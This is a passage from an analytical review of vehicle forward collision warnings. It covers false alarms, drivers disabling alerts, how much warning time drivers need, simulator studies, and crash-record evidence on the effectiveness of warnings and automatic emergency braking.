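| Closing on a stopped vehicle | 0.4% | 24% |
| Closing on a slower or accelerating vehicle | 31% | 54% |
| Oncoming traffic | 2% | 66% |
| Vehicle no longer detected four seconds later | 47% | 81% |

Together, these figures suggest that drivers did not brake after roughly six alerts in ten, but they braked most often where braking was most likely to be necessary. Only the alerts for slowing and stopped vehicles, a fifth of the total, usually called for a strong response. In the other situations a driver could often coast, change lanes or wait for the vehicle ahead to leave, so not braking did not necessarily mean disregarding the alert.

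The worrying cases are the alerts about slowing vehicles, where about one driver in five did not brake. The data do not show whether those drivers ignored the alert, were already slowing enough, or had decided to steer. Distrust is hard to measure from field data because a driver who ignores an alarm and one who correctly judges it unnecessary leave the same record.

### Switching the system off

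Turning the system off is a clearer sign of distrust. In the General Motors cars, the forward alert was off 6% of the time in Cadillacs whose drivers had chosen a vibrating seat, and 17% of the time in the Chevrolet Equinox, where the alerts were only beeps. The lane departure warning was off 38% of the time in those Cadillacs and 71% of the time in the Equinox. It issued a median of 37 alerts per 100 miles, over 30 times the rate of the imminent forward alert.

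The comparison between the vibrating seat and the beep is imperfect, because Cadillac buyers may differ from Chevrolet buyers, and those who chose the vibration already favoured it. The gap between the lane-departure and forward-collision warnings in the same cars is better evidence that frequent alerts lead drivers to switch a system off. Part of that gap may still exist because drifting over a lane marking is usually less alarming than closing on another car.

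Inspections of parked cars support this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, checks the settings of cars that owners bring to dealers for service. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* describes an early study of Hondas in which all but one car had forward collision warning on, but only a third had lane departure warning on. In 2024, IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* reported that front crash prevention was on in more than 90% of nearly 2,400 cars. Lane systems were on in 87%, up from 51% eight years earlier, an increase IIHS attributes largely to designs that annoy drivers less.

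Surveys give higher figures for switching off, but the figures are easy to misread. In 2025 an Australian insurer found that one driver in five had disabled safety features (Suncorp Group, *New AAMI Crash Index research shows one in five drivers*). The figures for individual features were 45% for lane systems, 16% for automatic emergency braking (AEB) and 11% for forward collision warning. The 45% cannot be a share of all drivers if only 20% had disabled anything, so these are presumably shares of the drivers who had turned something off or down. If that is right, about 2% of all drivers had turned forward collision warning off or down.

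The motoring site CarExpert's *Australian drivers are turning off annoying safety systems, study shows* reports that 16% of Australian drivers and 34% of British drivers turn off automatic emergency braking. The dealership inspections are more reliable than either figure because they don't depend on what drivers remember or admit, but they cover only cars taken to a dealer near Washington.

Drivers also turn systems off for reasons other than false alarms. In the insurer's survey, 23% said they did not need the help and 13% cited distrust. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) lists constant beeping as a reason alongside false alarms.

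### When unneeded alerts do no harm

In the General Motors cars, the early setting for alert timing was the most popular, even though the late setting halved the rate of imminent alerts, from 1.1 to 0.54 per 100 miles. Many owners tried the other settings during the first year or two and then went back to the early one, which suggests that drivers do not simply want as few alerts as possible.

Drivers did not appear to stop responding to alerts during a year in which most were unneeded. With the alert on at the early setting, they braked 0.11 seconds sooner than drivers did when the system was off and the car only recorded where an alert would have sounded. The difference is small, and people who turn alerts off may be slower to brake anyway.

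Unneeded alerts can also teach drivers to signal more. In the Michigan test, the lane drift warning shook the seat whenever a driver crossed a lane marking without signalling. Before the warnings were switched on, the system recorded triggers silently, and 51% of them came from deliberate manoeuvres, mostly lane changes without a signal, where the driver didn't need an alert. Once drivers felt the alerts, they signalled more, the share fell to 38%, and the rate of drift alerts roughly halved and stayed down for the rest of the test.

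Forward alerts had no such effect in Michigan, where their rate hardly changed (0.43 per 100 miles before and 0.41 after). In the General Motors cars, they became less frequent over time, but the decline was the same whether the system was on or off, so drivers' experience with the car is a more likely cause than the alerts.

Drivers in Michigan who received the most alerts overall rated their understanding of them at 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.5 for those who received the fewest. Nodine and colleagues suggest that repeated alerts help drivers learn how the system works. But the drivers with the most rear-end conflicts gave a similarly high score, so perhaps their alerts were easier to understand because more of them were correct.

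Drivers can also be wrong about whether an alert was false. In IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system*, a study of a system that watches the driver's face, some of the "false alarms" that owners reported came while they were looking away from the road to adjust the radio or navigation.

### Milder alerts, attention and patience

One remedy is to make the first alert mild and keep the loud one for imminent danger. In Michigan, 84% of drivers agreed that the seat vibrations were not annoying, compared with 72% for the sounds and 63% for the brake pulse that accompanied forward alerts, even though the vibrations were about 14 times as frequent as the forward alerts. Under the cost rule of Motro and colleagues, a milder alert justifies a lower threshold because a false alarm does less harm. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false loud alarm, the threshold is 9%. If a false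 mild alert is only a fifth as bad as a false loud one, the threshold drops to 2%, provided that the mild alert works as well. A dashboard light would not work as well, because the driver who most needs it is looking elsewhere.

Another approach is to warn according to where the driver is looking. SAVE-IT, a US research programme documented by the government's Volpe Center, aimed to delay or soften the forward alarm while the driver was attending to the car ahead. The sound could also stay off when the driver meant to overtake and the next lane was clear. The system judged attention from the driver's head pose. Adapting the warnings this way cut forward alerts by 60% to 70% in evaluations on a test track, on public roads and with existing field data. It also seemed to give inattentive drivers more time to respond when a car ahead braked unexpectedly on the track.

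In the invented example, a 65% cut would leave 35 false alarms per 100 hours. If the system still caught as many hazards, only one alarm in 40 would be true. Still, the alarms would come mainly when the driver was looking away, which is when they are most useful. The drawback is that a tired or preoccupied driver can face the car ahead without noticing that it is braking, and the system would then delay an alarm the driver needed.

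Waiting for more evidence also reduces false alarms. If errors in successive half-second clips were independent, requiring three flagged clips in a row would cut a 10% false alarm rate to 0.1%. The actual reduction is smaller because errors cluster. If a flagged clip has an 80% chance of being followed by another, which gives the average run of five clips used above, 64% of runs last at least three clips. The driver then hears 1.5 false alarms a minute instead of 2.4, and every true alarm comes a second later. *Observe Before You Alert* makes the same tradeoff with a learned observe action, which holds back an uncertain warning while the system gathers more video.

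## How much warning a driver needs

Each second that a system takes to gather evidence before warning the driver leaves one second less to react and brake. The delay a driver can tolerate depends on speed, road surface and attention.

### The time budget

For a driver with reaction time r who approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and brakes at a rate a, the latest useful alarm sounds at this time-to-collision (TTC):

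TTC = r + v/(2a)

A driver travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs a warning at a time-to-collision (TTC) of at least 1.5 + 14/(2 × 7) = 2.5 seconds to stop before a stationary obstacle. The car takes 3.5 seconds to stop, a second longer than the TTC, because TTC assumes constant speed, while the car's average speed during braking is half its initial speed.

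| Driver and road | 50 km/h | 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction 0.7 s, braking at 7 m/s² | 1.7 s | 2.5 s |
| Reaction 1.5 s, braking at 7 m/s² | 2.5 s | 3.3 s |
| Reaction 1.5 s, braking at 4 m/s² (wet road or a gentle foot) | 3.3 s | 4.6 s |

If the vehicle ahead is moving at a constant speed, the closing speed replaces v. A driver doing 90 km/h behind a lorry doing 50 km/h needs an alarm at a TTC of 2.3 seconds. The calculation is longer if the vehicle ahead is braking, because the closing speed keeps growing.

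Soica (2026), in *Beyond Time to Collision*, uses the term "point of no return" for the moment when the gap falls below the distance the car needs to stop. With the same hard braking, it comes 1.0 second before impact at 50 km/h and 1.8 seconds before at 90 km/h. At a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds, a car can still stop from 50 km/h but not from 90 km/h, which supports Soica's argument that TTC alone does not show whether a crash is avoidable. Soica's software estimates the point of no return from dashcam video. A warning has to come before that point by the driver's full reaction time.

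### A warning 1.1 seconds ahead

The best benchmark results of 2026 fall well short of these figures. With the false alarm rate capped at 10%, PRE-ACT, a network by Hicsonmez and colleagues, had a mean time-to-accident of 1.13 seconds on CAP and 1.07 seconds on DADA. The two sets of figures are directly comparable because time-to-accident equals the TTC at the alarm when the driver does nothing.

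If the alarm sounds T seconds before impact, the driver has v × (T − r) metres left for braking, and the car hits the obstacle at a speed of √(v² − 2av(T − r)). The table gives the impact speed for a car doing 50 km/h that brakes at 7 metres per second squared.

| Alarm before impact | Reaction 0.7 s | Reaction 1.0 s | Reaction 1.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 s | 39 km/h | 48 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 23 km/h | 36 km/h | 50 km/h |
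| 2.0 s | stops | just stops | 36 km/h |
| 2.5 s | stops | stops | just stops |

A warning 1.1 seconds before a collision comes too late for a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to start braking. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 0.7 seconds slows to 39 km/h before hitting the obstacle, which cuts the car's kinetic energy by 40%. At 90 km/h, the same driver still hits it at 79 km/h.

A system with a short average warning time can still give some useful warnings, though. If it warned 2.2 seconds ahead in half of accidents and missed the rest, its mean would also be 1.1 seconds, but the quick driver at 50 km/h would avoid half the crashes. Papers that report only the mean leave out this spread, which matters more to drivers than a tenth of a second added to the mean.

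Better software can help only to a limited extent. If the alarm sounds at the average anomaly onset in CAP, 1.86 seconds before the accident, a driver at 50 km/h with a 1.5-second reaction time still hits a stationary obstacle at about 40 km/h.

A prediction 1.1 seconds ahead would suit automatic braking better than a driver warning, because a car travelling at 50 km/h that braked hard at once would stop just over a metre short of the obstacle. But a system that wrongly flags up to 10% of safe clips is far too unreliable to control the brakes.

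### How quickly drivers brake

A driver's reaction time depends on the event. *A farewell to brake reaction times?* (Markkula, Engström and colleagues, 2016) cites a widely used set of values from a review published in 2000: 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully expected event, 1.25 seconds for a common one such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise such as something entering the driver's path. Critics replied that drivers react to surprises in a second or less when the situation is urgent enough. *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations*, which combines four braking studies, also gives a lower average for an unexpected object, about 1.1 seconds.

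Markkula and colleagues examined recordings of 116 real rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, lorries and buses. They measured urgency by looming, which is how fast the vehicle ahead grows in the driver's view relative to its current size. Looming is roughly 1/TTC, so a value of 0.2 per second corresponds to a TTC of about five seconds.

In 142 events, the driver looked back at the road after looming had passed 0.2. All but one of these drivers began braking within a second of looking back, and the average delay was 0.42 seconds. In another 122 events, the driver was already watching or looked back earlier. Two-thirds of these drivers braked within a second of looming reaching 0.2, 16% braked before it did, and 18% took longer. Markkula and colleagues conclude that drivers respond quickly to the visible growth of the vehicle ahead, and that it is misleading to describe them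 as reacting slowly to a single "hazard onset" chosen by a researcher.

For a warning system, this means that looking up may take most of a distracted driver's delay. If an alarm brings the driver's eyes back to the road within half a second, and the obstacle is less than five seconds away, braking could begin about 0.9 seconds after the alarm. The 0.42-second average is probably a little low, because it leaves out the few drivers who never braked. The recordings also exclude encounters that ended safely without hard braking.

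### Early and late alarms in a simulator

*Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2002) tested alarm timing on 120 drivers aged 25 to 55 in a moving-base simulator. The drivers thought they were judging the simulator's realism. Occasionally a voice asked them to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit four appeared in a rapidly changing display. In two drives, one at 35 mph and one at 55 mph, pressing the button also made the car ahead brake hard, while other traffic made it difficult to steer around that car.

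The warning software used an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds. It calculated the early alarm for gentle braking at 0.40 g (3.9 metres per second squared) and the late alarm for hard braking at 0.75 g. On average, the early alarm sounded 0.15 seconds after the car ahead began to brake, and the late alarm sounded after 1.34 seconds.

| | No alarm | Late alarm | Early alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters that ended in a collision | 45.5% | 22.5% | 8.8% |
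| Average collision speed (avoided collisions count as zero) | 4.7 m/s | 1.7 m/s | 0.9 m/s |
| Time from the car ahead braking to the driver releasing the accelerator | 2.21 s | 2.10 s | 1.35 s |
| Time from first pressing the brake to braking hardest | 1.42 s | 1.74 s | 1.91 s |

Both alarms reduced collisions, and the early one reduced them more. The difference in collision speed between the two alarms was not statistically significant.

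Even the late alarm was early compared with the dashcam benchmarks. The reported distances and speeds imply that a driver who did nothing would have hit the car 2.7 to 3.3 seconds after the late alarm and 3.6 to 4.7 seconds after the early one. Almost a quarter of the encounters with a late alarm still ended in a collision, although the alarm gave more than twice 1.1 seconds of warning.

The alarms helped by making drivers release the accelerator sooner. They did not make drivers move to the brake faster or brake harder, and drivers with the early alarm braked more gradually, which may also reduce the risk of being hit from behind. On average, drivers released the accelerator only slightly sooner with the late alarm than without one, so its benefit probably came from the slowest drivers. When Lee and colleagues sorted the responses into six groups, 85% of encounters in the slowest group ended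 in a collision. That group contained 24 encounters without an alarm, 7 with the late alarm and 3 with the early one.

Drivers released the accelerator 1.14 seconds after the early alarm and 0.76 seconds after the late one. Moving the foot to the brake took roughly another 0.4 seconds, so the usual assumption of a 1.5-second reaction time fits the early alarm well. The assumed deceleration of 7 metres per second squared is more optimistic, since drivers averaged between 0.56 and 0.60 g, or about 5.7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the warning needed at 90 km/h rises from 3.3 to 3.7 seconds.

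Lee and colleagues had another 20 drivers face the milder of the two emergencies without the counting task, and compared them with distracted drivers from the first experiment. Undistracted drivers released the accelerator 0.76 seconds after the alarm, and distracted drivers after 1.04 seconds. The early alarm cut the estimated share of collisions from 14.2% to 0.7% for undistracted drivers and from 37.9% to 2.1% for distracted ones. The exact percentages are unreliable because they come from a statistical model based on about 20 encounters per group.

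Drivers also did better with experience. In the first experiment, 38% of first emergencies and 12.5% of second ones ended in a collision, and drivers released the accelerator 0.4 seconds sooner after their second alarm. The first emergency is the better guide to real driving, where a driver may go years between emergencies. The simulator was also easier than real driving because every alarm was correct. A third experiment made the alarm 10 decibels louder or quieter and found no systematic effect, which suggests that the alarm works mainly by redirecting the driver's attention.

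### Can an alarm come too early?

Some drivers did not act on correct alarms. Lee and colleagues treat 46 of the 159 warned encounters as failures to comply, and suggest distrust or misunderstanding as possible reasons. That count is probably too high, because it includes 29 encounters in which drivers released the accelerator after the late alarm at roughly the average time for that alarm. Better evidence that some drivers did not comply is that 10 of the 79 encounters with the early alarm fell into groups in which drivers typically released the accelerator more than two seconds after it.

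Drivers may also respond more slowly to early alarms because the danger is less visible then. In the recordings of Markkula and colleagues, drivers who looked back at the road before looming reached 0.2 per second almost always took more than a second to react, and some took several seconds. Early alarms may still help, because the driver is already watching the road when the danger grows.

In the simulator study *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors*, drivers took longer to brake in near-collisions with a warning than in those without one, and the warnings did not noticeably increase their safety margin. The study did not distract the drivers, so they may have had little to gain from a warning. Lee and colleagues did find that warnings helped undistracted drivers, so the evidence for such drivers is mixed.

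Early alarms are most promising when the driver cannot yet see the danger. *Driving-Simulator-Based Test on the Effectiveness of Auditory Red-Light Running Vehicle Warning System* tested warnings about vehicles about to run a red light across the driver's path. Drivers braked in 216 of 250 encounters, and they reacted much faster when the warning came five seconds ahead. A windscreen camera could seldom give that much warning, because it cannot see a vehicle hidden by a building.

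The University of Michigan's *How to warn of impending crashes without annoying drivers?* describes the compromise researchers sought in timing forward collision warnings. They asked drivers to brake at the last moment with normal, comfortably hard or hard pressure, and used the results to estimate when most attentive drivers would already have braked. The alarm should sound just after that, while there is still time to avoid the crash.

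At some speeds, no alarm time suits both attentive drivers and those who react slowly. Suppose an attentive driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared. At 90 km/h, this driver has to start braking at a time to collision (TTC) of 4.2 seconds, well before the slow driver needs the alarm at 3.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, the attentive driver can wait until 2.3 seconds, but the slow driver needs the alarm at 2.5 seconds. Under these assumptions, below about 57 km/h, any alarm early enough for the slow driver will sometimes sound before an attentive driver has any reason to brake.

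### Warning times in official tests

The US New Car Assessment Program tests forward collision warning on a straight, dry road in daylight. NHTSA's *Forward Collision Warning System Confirmation Test* (2013) sets a minimum TTC for the alert in three situations, all with the tested car at 45 mph (72 km/h). The last column shows how much time that minimum leaves the driver to react, assuming braking at 7 metres per second squared.

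| Situation | Minimum TTC at the alert | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 2.1 s | 0.7 s |
| Car 30 m ahead brakes at 0.3 g | 2.4 s | 1.3 s |
| Car ahead holds 20 mph | 2.0 s | 1.2 s |

The minimum warning for the stopped car is enough only for a driver who reacts very quickly. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would hit the car at about 55 km/h. A system passes if it meets the minimum in five of seven trials. If drivers can adjust the timing of the warning, only one setting has to meet the minimum.

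According to NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025), 92% of new vehicles met the criteria in 2023, up from about 6% in 2011. The programme kept its existing forward collision warning credit for model year 2026 and postponed tougher braking tests to model year 2027.

In its new tests of dynamic brake support, NHTSA simulates a driver who brakes 1.0 second after the warning, at an average of 0.4 g. The car has to add enough braking force to avoid hitting a stopped car at speeds up to 100 km/h. To stop from 100 km/h without that help, the simulated driver would need the warning when the stopped car is still 4.5 seconds away. In NHTSA's earlier research on 12 models, only one avoided the stopped car at every speed up to 100 km/h.

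On 24 November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a proposal to move major carmakers' deadline for meeting the separate US standard on warning and automatic braking from September 2029 to September 2031. In Europe, Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2025) covers cars, motorcycles, pedestrians and cyclists. Its assessment also includes driver state, which makes sense because a distracted driver needs an earlier alarm.

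The best dashcam networks give a mean warning time of only about half the US minimum, but under very different conditions. The US test for a stopped car starts 150 metres away, 7.5 seconds before impact, with nothing blocking the view, whereas many dashcam accidents develop within two seconds. Existing warning systems already give about two seconds on a clear road with a car ahead, so a learned risk score can add more in crossing and cut-in accidents, where there is less time to warn.

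### When there is no room to stop

An earlier warning helps even when the driver cannot stop in time, because extra braking lowers the impact speed. For a driver at 90 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, an alarm 2.0 seconds before impact reduces the impact speed to 76 km/h. An alarm at 2.5 seconds reduces it to 60 km/h, and one at 3.0 seconds to 36 km/h. Each extra half-second of warning removes the same amount of energy but takes more off the impact speed than the last. A system that warns slightly too late for a full stop can therefore still prevent most of the harm.

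At high speed, steering around an obstacle needs less warning than braking. Moving two metres sideways at 4 metres per second squared takes one second at any speed. At 90 km/h, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time could avoid a stationary car with 2.5 seconds of warning, compared with 3.3 seconds for braking. This is a rough minimum, because it ignores the time the car takes to begin turning and to straighten up afterwards. The next lane must also be clear, which a forward camera cannot confirm. Drivers seldom steer without braking, which happened in only four of the 323 rear-end events that Markkula and colleagues analysed.

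An early, mild alert can also prepare a driver to brake. If the driver's foot is already over the pedal when the urgent alarm sounds, reaction time falls by about 0.4 seconds. If that alarm sounds two seconds before impact at 50 km/h, cutting reaction time from 1.5 to 1.1 seconds lowers the impact speed from 36 to 16 km/h.

*Evaluation of Multimodal and Multi-Staged Alerting Strategies for Forward Collision Warning Systems* used a simulator to compare warnings that escalate in stages with single warnings. The staged warnings led to better car-following and did better on objective measures of usefulness, but drivers trusted them less and rated the experience worse, possibly because the first stage often warns of a danger that never develops.

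## Whether early warnings prevent crashes

Simulated emergencies come every few minutes and hurt nobody, so they cannot settle whether warnings prevent crashes over years of ordinary driving. The argument that they do has six premises:

1. Many crashes happen because a driver notices a hazard late.
2. A camera can see the hazard early enough for a warning to help.
3. The system recognises the hazard.
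4. The driver responds in time.
5. False alarms do not cancel the gain.
6. Drivers do not take more risk because they feel protected.

The first four conditions must all hold in the same crash, so their shares multiply. As an invented example, suppose that drivers notice the hazard late in 50% of crashes, a camera could show it in time in 60% of those, the system recognises 70% of the visible hazards and 60% of warned drivers respond in time. Warnings would then prevent 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 13% of crashes. A system that recognised every visible hazard would prevent only 18%, and needless alarms or riskier driving would lower both figures.

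Premise 2 is true of only some crashes. In the clips used by Moura and colleagues, which were limited to frontal conflicts with cars and lorries, people could recognise the hazard only 1.6 seconds ahead on average. Premise 3 has weak support, because Chitraranjan and colleagues found that most camera-only systems had been inadequately tested, and even the best dashcam networks fail to predict most crashes more than 1.5 seconds ahead. Premise 4 held for most drivers in the simulator study by Lee and colleagues, but the alarms in that study came much earlier than those of the dashcam networks. Premise 5 seems to hold for the forward warnings now on sale, which more than nine in ten owners leave switched on, but probably not for a network that gives a false alarm every few minutes.

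### Hazards noticed late

The best support for premise 1 comes from rear-end crashes. In 54% of the real events that Markkula and colleagues timed, the driver looked back at the road late and then braked quickly, so an alarm that made the driver look sooner would probably have helped.

Drivers also look away on many trips that end safely, so recordings of only the events that went badly do not show how much a late look raises the risk. In the other 46% of events, the driver would have learned little from an alarm.

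Some crashes happen even though the driver notices the hazard at once. If two cars are travelling 25 metres apart at 90 km/h and the front one brakes hard, the rear driver has to brake equally hard within one second to avoid a collision. Drivers in the simulator took about 1.2 seconds to brake even after the late alarm, so an alarm that sounded the instant the front car braked would still come too late for the average driver, who should have left a longer gap.

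Rear-end crashes are also relatively mild. PARTS, a data-sharing partnership between carmakers and the US government, published *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* in 2022. In its crash records, about 1% of rear-end crashes involved a serious or fatal injury, compared with 5% of crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. A driver who leaves the road because of speed, alcohol or sleep may have had no hazard ahead to notice. Premise 1 is therefore well supported for a common type of crash, but that type accounts for a smaller share of deaths than of crashes.

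### Feeling protected

A driver who relies on the car to warn of danger may follow more closely, drive faster or look at a phone for longer, which is called risk compensation. If warnings prevent 30% of the crashes in dangerous situations, but the driver gets into 20% more of those situations, the number of crashes falls to 0.7 × 1.2 = 84% of what it was, a reduction of 16% instead of 30%. If the driver got into about 43% more dangerous situations, the number of crashes would not fall.

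The field tests show no sign that drivers began to follow more closely. If they had, they should have triggered more forward alerts, but the alert rate hardly changed in the Michigan test and fell in the General Motors cars.

Both results are limited. The Michigan drivers drove only about 2,000 miles each, which may be too little for habits to change. Alert counts also miss the most worrying behaviour, because a driver who looks at a phone on an empty road triggers no alert.

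Crash records partly address the objection that drivers may take more risks when they have driver assistance, even though the records don't measure behaviour. Any extra rear-end crashes caused by following too closely are already counted, so a measured reduction in rear-end crashes is a net gain. That reduction does not cover other crashes, such as running off the road while reading a message. PARTS acknowledges that its 2022 study did not directly account for driving behaviour and lists risky driving among the subjects for later work.

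Drivers are probably more likely to compensate when the car does more of the driving, as Autopilot did in the Culver City crash. They might also rely more on a system that is supposed to warn them several seconds ahead than on one that beeps late, but records from today's cars cannot show whether they would.

### Crash records for warning alone and warning with braking

Researchers have used two main designs to measure how forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) affect real crashes. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017), an IIHS study, compared crash rates per insured vehicle year in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Most comparisons were between cars with an optional system and cars of the same model whose buyers had not paid for it. This controls for differences between models, but people who pay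 extra for a safety system may be more careful drivers.

PARTS used a design called quasi-induced exposure, which doesn't require knowing how far each car travelled. It compares the number of cars that hit the vehicle in front with the number hit from behind. A car's chance of being hit from behind depends mainly on how much it is driven, not on its own warning system, so the number of struck cars is used as a measure of exposure. Suppose that, among cars without a warning system, 1,000 struck another vehicle and 1,000 were struck, a ratio of 1. If 420 cars with the system struck another vehicle and 500 were struck, the ratio is 0.84, and the estimated reduction in striking crashes is 16%.

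The 2022 study covered 93 vehicle models and crashes in 13 states from 2016 to August 2021. Its statistical model also adjusted for vehicle model, crash year, driver age, weather, light and speed limit. The table shows the estimated reduction in crashes in which the equipped car hit the vehicle in front, with 95% confidence intervals for the PARTS figures.

| Design and type of crash | FCW alone | FCW with AEB |
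|---|---|---|
| Rates per insured vehicle year, all crashes | 27% | 50% |
| Rates per insured vehicle year, crashes with injuries | 20% | 56% |
| Quasi-induced exposure, all crashes | 16% (13 to 20) | 49% (48 to 50) |
| Quasi-induced exposure, crashes with injuries | 19% (13 to 25) | 53% (51 to 54) |
| Quasi-induced exposure, serious or fatal injuries | 21% (−7 to 41) | 42% (33 to 50) |

Both designs indicate that warnings alone prevent some rear-end crashes and that warnings with braking prevent about half. Whether warnings alone prevent serious rear-end crashes is uncertain, because the interval for that effect includes zero. The estimates also depend on which data are included. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) first reported a reduction of about 40% for systems with automatic braking. The figure rose to 50% after the researchers added cars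 from Fiat Chrysler and another year of crashes from some states.

The two estimates for warnings alone, 27% and 16%, may differ because the studies were designed differently. Cicchino also found that other vehicles hit the cars with FCW alone 13% less often. Dividing the striking rate by the struck rate, as PARTS does, gives 0.73 / 0.87 = 0.84, a 16% reduction that matches the lower estimate. The lower estimate is fairer if the cars with FCW had more careful owners. But drivers who get a warning may also brake sooner and more gently, which would help the driver behind, and the lower estimate would then leave out part of the benefit. It is unclear from the evidence which of these is right. PARTS also got generally similar results when it replaced struck cars with cars in angled collisions at intersections, which counts against study design as the reason the estimates differ.

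Cars with both FCW and AEB, by contrast, were hit from behind 20% more often, since a car that brakes hard by itself leaves the driver behind less time to react. If cars without either system were in 200 rear-end crashes, half as the striking car and half as the struck one, Cicchino's figures imply 170 for cars with both systems (50 striking and 120 struck) and 160 for cars with FCW alone (73 striking and 87 struck). By this count, warnings alone did slightly better.

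Newer evidence makes the increase doubtful. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* reports a check based on each vehicle's mileage, which estimated a 50% reduction from AEB, compared with 48% from the crash-based method. If other vehicles had hit the equipped cars 20% more often, a method that uses struck cars to measure exposure would have given about 58%. This assumes that the check used struck cars for comparison, as the 2022 study did.

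All these studies record whether the factory fitted a system, not whether the driver had it on. For FCW the correction is small. If one driver in ten had switched it off, a 16% reduction among all equipped cars would mean about 18% among those with the warning on. The studies also count only police-reported crashes, and they pool all makers' systems, so their averages combine well-timed warnings with poor ones.

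### Where the record of warnings alone stops

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) linked equipment data for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states and found 2.1 million vehicles in crashes relevant to the systems it examined. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduced rear-end crashes by 49% overall, rising from 46% in 2015–2017 models to 52% in 2021–2023 models. It reduced frontal crashes with pedestrians and other people outside vehicles by only 9%.

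The 2025 study has no figure for warnings alone, because few newer models have FCW without AEB. The PARTS estimate of 16% therefore comes from cars no newer than model year 2020. Carmakers may have improved their warnings since then, but almost every new car that warns also brakes automatically, so the two effects are now hard to separate in crash records.

Injury figures are better for the newest cars. NHTSA reports that AEB was associated with 55% fewer rear-end crashes with moderate or worse injuries. MITRE, the non-profit that runs PARTS, reports nearly 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes for models from 2021 to 2023. The improvement from older to newer models suggests that better sensing and software still prevent more crashes. The data do not show how much of this improvement came from earlier warnings, better braking or newer cars in general.

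### Trucks, fleets and company claims

Commercial vehicles offer a separate test because many fleets record video of every journey. Teoh's *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash rates* (2021) studied the heaviest class of US trucks on motorways from 2017 to 2019. The data came from SmartDrive Systems, which supplies video recorders to fleets, and included how far the trucks travelled and how each crash happened. The study estimated that trucks with forward collision warning (FCW) had 22 percent fewer crashes (USDOT, *Study Estimated 22 Percent Reduction in Large Truck Crashes*, 2025).

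The 22% figure is close to the estimates for cars, which is somewhat reassuring. But fleets that buy warning systems may also train their drivers better or replace old trucks sooner, which could reduce crashes too. The figure is for warning systems in general, not specifically for camera-only units that fleets can attach to a windscreen.

The largest field study of a camera-based warning is the General Motors study by Flannagan and colleagues, which measured braking rather than crashes. If the alert caused drivers to brake 0.11 seconds earlier, as the study found, it would shorten the stopping distance from 90 km/h by about 2.8 metres. Under hard braking, that would reduce a 36 km/h impact to about 28 km/h.

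The amount of driving needed explains why good trials of a new device are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 16% reduction, a trial needs enough crashes for the difference to be about 2.8 times its random variation. With N crashes in the group without the device, the condition is

0.16N = 2.8 × √(1.84N),

which gives N ≈ 560. The Michigan cars had one rear-end crash in 213,000 miles. At that rate, each group would have to drive about 120 million miles. A fleet of 500 buses that each cover 40,000 miles a year, with the device in half of them, would need 12 years. Heavy city traffic would shorten this, but a trial with a few dozen buses could not detect the effect in any reasonable time.

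Smaller trials can count alerts or hard braking instead, and a company selling the device can report a large fall in either, but this does not show that crashes fell too. Comparisons before and after installation can also mislead, because fleets tend to buy safety equipment after a bad year. If a fleet that averages 10 crashes a year has 15 by bad luck and then installs cameras, it will probably have about 10 the next year, a fall of a third even if the cameras do nothing. A trial avoids this by equipping some vehicles chosen at random and comparing them with the rest over the same months.

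Who did the evaluation also matters. IIHS is funded by insurers, who benefit from fewer crashes whichever product prevents them. The US government pays for PARTS, but carmakers supply the data, and all participants must agree before a study goes ahead. PARTS is therefore less independent than an outside evaluator, although its 2022 estimate for FCW was lower than IIHS's. Nexar's published results for BADAS come from recorded videos and don't show whether it prevents crashes. Chitraranjan and colleagues describe two academic systems with even less evidence, whose developers reported results on only two to six images.

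### Braking instead of warning

A computer that recognises an imminent collision can brake at once, without waiting for the driver to react. The low-speed AEB in Cicchino's study worked only up to 19 mph and gave no warning before braking, yet it reduced rear-end striking crashes by 43%, compared with 27% for FCW alone. Part of this estimate compares Volvos, which had the system as standard, with other makers' luxury cars, so differences between owners may account for some of the reduction.

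In the PARTS figures, cars with FCW and AEB had 39% fewer rear-end striking crashes than cars with FCW alone (0.51 / 0.84 = 0.61). Lane systems show a similar difference. Lane departure warning alone reduced crashes in which a single vehicle left the road by an estimated 3%, with an interval that included zero, and adding steering support raised the reduction to 8%. Some of the advantage may come from better sensors in cars that can brake or steer, but removing the driver's reaction time probably explains most of it.

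A warning is still useful when the system is not sure enough to brake. Under the cost rule of Motro and colleagues, the warning threshold is 9% when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm. If a false emergency stop is five times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for braking is 5 / (10 + 5) = 33%. Between 9% and 33%, the system should warn and leave the braking to the driver, who may see something that the camera does not. These costs are invented, but as long as a false stop is worse than a false alarm, only a warning makes sense at some probabilities.

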